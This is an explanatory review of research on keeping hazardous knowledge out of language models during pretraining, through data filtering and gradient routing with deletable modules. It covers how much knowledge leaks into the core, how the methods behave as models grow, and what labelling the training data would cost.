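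A model can learn part of a filtered subject from articles on neighbouring subjects. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained one 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia without its biology articles, and another without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. The second model was worse at predicting biology text, so the neighbouring articles had evidently taught the first one some biology. But the second model also learned much less about those neighbouring subjects. In a relearning test, the first model needed 85 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an unfiltered model, and the second needed 92 million.

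### How gradient routing works

A filter has to find the relevant text in advance, and the model learns from whatever it misses. Gradient routing instead controls where in the network the learning takes place. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, applied it to a small language model in three steps:

1. Before training, they added extra neurons to some of the model's layers.
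2. During training, all the neurons took part in every prediction. On marked text, however, the extra neurons learned as usual, while the original neurons in those layers learned little or nothing.
3. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the rest of the model on other text to repair the damage.

In simplified form, let *r* be 1 for marked text and 0 for the rest, and let *α* be the step size. The extra neurons are the module and everything else is the core. The weights then change as follows:

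$$\theta_{\text{core}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{core}} - \alpha\,(1-r)\,\nabla_{\text{core}}\,\ell, \qquad \theta_{\text{module}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{module}} - \alpha\,\nabla_{\text{module}}\,\ell.$$

The researchers tried to remove a model's knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of a collection of children's stories. When they marked every such story, a model trained on filtered data was the most resistant to relearning. When they left some unmarked, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, especially when they routed more text.

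### Freezing and absorption

Two separate effects keep knowledge out of the core. One is that the training rule freezes the core on marked text, so the core learns nothing from that text however large the prediction error is. This effect does not depend on gradient pressure.

The core can learn from unmarked text. But if the module has already learned about forests from the marked stories, the module also helps predict the unmarked ones, which leaves less error for the core to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption, and it is the same as the gradient-pressure argument, with the module as the resource.

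The connection is closest if the core and the module each contribute a score for every possible token and the model adds the two. Their predictions then combine as a product of experts, so the core receives very little gradient when the module already predicts the right answer. Real modules contribute to a network's inner layers instead of its final scores, so the match is approximate. Unlike a calculator, a module also starts out untrained and has to learn the subject before it can relieve any pressure.

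The argument implies that a module can absorb learning only if it is active when the model processes the unmarked text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with an older design, DEMix, in which only one module per layer is active at a time. When only some forest stories were marked, only the DEMix module for ordinary stories learned from the unmarked ones, and deleting the forest module removed nothing.

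Absorption can also spread beyond the marked words. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". They deleted the module, repaired the model and retrained it on two documents about dangerous biology. Its loss on such text was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The result hardly changed when they left the 20 tokens out of the measurement. But the separation was far from clean, since the deletion had raised the loss on ordinary text even more than on the biology before the repair.

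### How much leaks into the core

Shilov and colleagues measured how much the core learns from unmarked text. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons as a module for Spanish. Their variant, selective gradient masking, sets the gradient on the core's weights to zero for marked text. It also switches the module off for text known to be safe, so the core learns to work without it. Text without a label trains both the core and the module.

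The researchers define leakage by comparison with ordinary training. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled. After the researchers deleted the module, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. Leakage was therefore 965,000 divided by 144 million, or 0.7%. For a filter, leakage would be 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

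In the researchers' largest model, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was higher in the smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters. These figures may be too low, because the researchers left out a correction they used elsewhere for models that merely give Spanish words extremely low probabilities after the deletion. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate, since it shares few words with English.

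Shilov and colleagues' gradient measurements only partly support absorption. As expected, unlabelled Spanish text changed the Spanish module much more than English text did. But it changed the core almost as much as English text did, and under the gradient-pressure argument, that effect should have been small. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes may matter more than their size.

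On Wikipedia, the same method removed more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict one. Relearning the biology took 92 million tokens, as many as with the strict filter, compared with 13 million after a leading unlearning method. Training with the method took 5% or 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

### Four removable subjects in one model

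The largest test so far is by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a project of the company AE Studio with Anthropic. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds several small modules to each layer, one for each subject a developer may want to remove. The output of the extended part of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

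where $E_1$ is the core, which is always on, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 possible combinations of subjects.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module are both active. The module always learns, but the core learns only some of the time. On general text, the core always learns. Occasionally a random module is also active and learns too, so that the core works well with or without a module.

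The researchers first tried this on two million children's stories sorted into 48 topics, four of which had modules. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 0.78 means the model does as well as the ordinary one did after 78% of its training.

| Method | Other topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
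|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, with a separate model for each combination | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Deleting a module was about as effective as never training on the topic. But the filtered models, which were trained without any stories on the removed topics, still scored 0.78 on those topics. Training on other stories had given them most of what they needed, presumably grammar and the usual structure of a story.

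The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters. The general text was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. As before, deleting the modules had about the same effect as filtering, even after fine-tuning on half a million tokens of the removed subject. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of the unlearning method.

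These runs are also good evidence for absorption. The core learned from about half of the batches on removable subjects, although *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic's simplified account of the method, describes only the virology module as learning from virology text. Text on these subjects also appeared in training three or four times as often as its natural share. Even though the core trained on so much of it, the model without the modules predicted it about as badly as a filtered model, so freezing alone can't explain the result.

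Absorption without freezing was much weaker. When the core learned from every story on the removable topics in one version of the children's-story experiment, the model scored 0.89 on those topics with the modules deleted, and 0.97 after relearning. When the core learned from none of these stories, the scores were 0.69 and 0.78. In the first version, the core and the modules started with equally little knowledge of these topics, so the modules had no answers to supply. Freezing the core for part of the time lets a module get ahead of it, as a calculator is from the beginning.

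Absorption matters most when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed a random half of the labels from the training text of a 400-million-parameter model and kept every module active on the unlabelled text. With the modules deleted, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while a filter that treated unlabelled text as harmless scored 0.85. However, real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text rather than a random sample, and Roland and colleagues list that case among their open questions.

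### Larger models

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. On removed subjects, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The researchers suspect that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning general language, whereas larger ones increasingly learn what is specific to the subject, which they can't learn from general text.

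The comparison is relative, and Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Resistance to relearning also rose with size, but the amount of relearning text stayed fixed at half a million tokens. That is about 20% of the text on each subject in the smallest model's training data, and about 0.2% of the text in the largest model's. If an attacker's supply of text grew with the model, resistance might improve less with size, or not at all. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.

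Nobody has tested the method at the scale of today's leading models, and Anthropic has not used it in any of its products. It is also unknown whether the separation survives post-training.

Applying the rule to a finished model doesn't work, as one would expect from a method that only redirects new learning. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried it on a pretrained mixture-of-experts model. After the researchers deleted the new experts, the model still answered 68.4% of WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge correctly. The paper adds two mechanisms to move existing knowledge out of the original experts, but using only one of them left the score at 65.9% or 70.2%, depending on which was used.

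### Skills without a boundary

People can describe what counts as virology, and most documents clearly have nothing to do with it. The four removable subjects together had only 1% as much text as the general material. The modules also seem to have held narrow subject knowledge. In sample sentences, deleting a module raised the loss mainly on specialised words such as "fission", and hardly at all on other words.

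The Lisp module comes closest to containing a skill. But the general text included 2.4 billion tokens of code in other languages, so deleting the module would leave whatever the core had learned about programming in general.

Arithmetic would be harder to confine. A developer could mark worksheets and worked sums, train a module on them, and hope that it absorbs what the model would otherwise learn from invoices and computer programs. This could work, because a module that can multiply would also help with invoices, but only if the module is active when the model reads them. In the 800-million-parameter runs, each module was active for only about 5% of the general text, and selective gradient masking switches the module off for text marked as safe. Invoices in either category would therefore put almost full pressure on the core to learn multiplication.

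The developer would therefore have to leave most text unlabelled, with the module on. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that this can work, because Shilov and colleagues left 90% of the non-biology text unlabelled and still removed a good deal of the model's knowledge of biology. The other 10% trained the core to work without the module. For arithmetic, the text used for this would have to contain almost no sums, but a developer could probably find enough of it.

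Removing the pressure to learn planning or to model people would be much harder. A corpus that never required a model to follow someone's plan or guess what someone wants would exclude most stories, conversations, news reports and instructions. If the developer routed all of that excluded text to a module, the module would learn most of what makes the model useful, and deleting it would leave a model with very little ability.

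Galliamov, Choenni and Titov (2026), in *Knowledge Offloading*, found a limit of this kind in models that had already been trained. They removed 12% of the weights from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained small add-on memories for topics such as history and mathematics to compensate. The smallest Llama model's MMLU score fell only from 56% to 52%. When they removed 20%, performance dropped sharply despite the memories. This suggests that only a modest part of a language model divides neatly by topic. It doesn't show that widely useful weights are impossible to move, because the training method deliberately kept them in the shared part.

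Labels can also describe outcomes instead of text. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid with two kinds of target, diamonds and ghosts, and a separate module for reaching each. When they could see which target the agent had reached, only that target's module learned from the episode. With 5% oversight, the diamond module did about as well as other methods with six times as much oversight. So in reinforcement learning, a developer might be able to isolate a harmful behaviour by its results. The method separated the two goals, but both modules needed to know how to move around the grid, and each presumably learned that skill.

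### What labelling would take

Filtering a corpus takes little computation compared with training a model on it. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model, and the filtering run took a day and a half on 80 processors. Rathi and Radford labelled every token with a classifier of 224 million parameters. Running a model on text takes about a third as much computation per parameter as training it on that text, so a classifier of that size would add roughly 0.1% to the computation needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters.

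Deciding what the classifier should look for is harder. Rathi and Radford used an existing model's internal features to find medical words and phrases, and trained their classifier on 8.2 million tokens labelled this way. They acknowledge that this identifies medical *knowledge*, which is only a stand-in for the text that teaches medical ability. For a skill such as planning, text about the skill could be very different from text that teaches it, because a passage can teach planning without mentioning it.

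One alternative they suggest is to estimate directly how much each piece of text contributes to a capability. These methods usually need a gradient for every document, and calculating one takes about as much compute as training on that document. Labelling would therefore roughly double the compute needed for training, unless estimates from a much smaller model were good enough. The developer would also need a reliable test of the capability to measure each document's contribution.

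Classifier mistakes are also likely to matter more for skills. Judging by its accuracy score, the medical classifier missed about one medical token in ten, yet the filter was extremely effective, probably because the missed tokens were borderline ones that taught the model little medicine. When Rathi and Radford added random errors to the labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A classifier for arithmetic could easily miss sums that teach as much as the ones it catches, since an invoice can teach multiplication about as well as a worksheet. By the earlier coverage estimate, if the classifier missed one sum in ten, the model would make only about twice as many arithmetic mistakes as it would without filtering.
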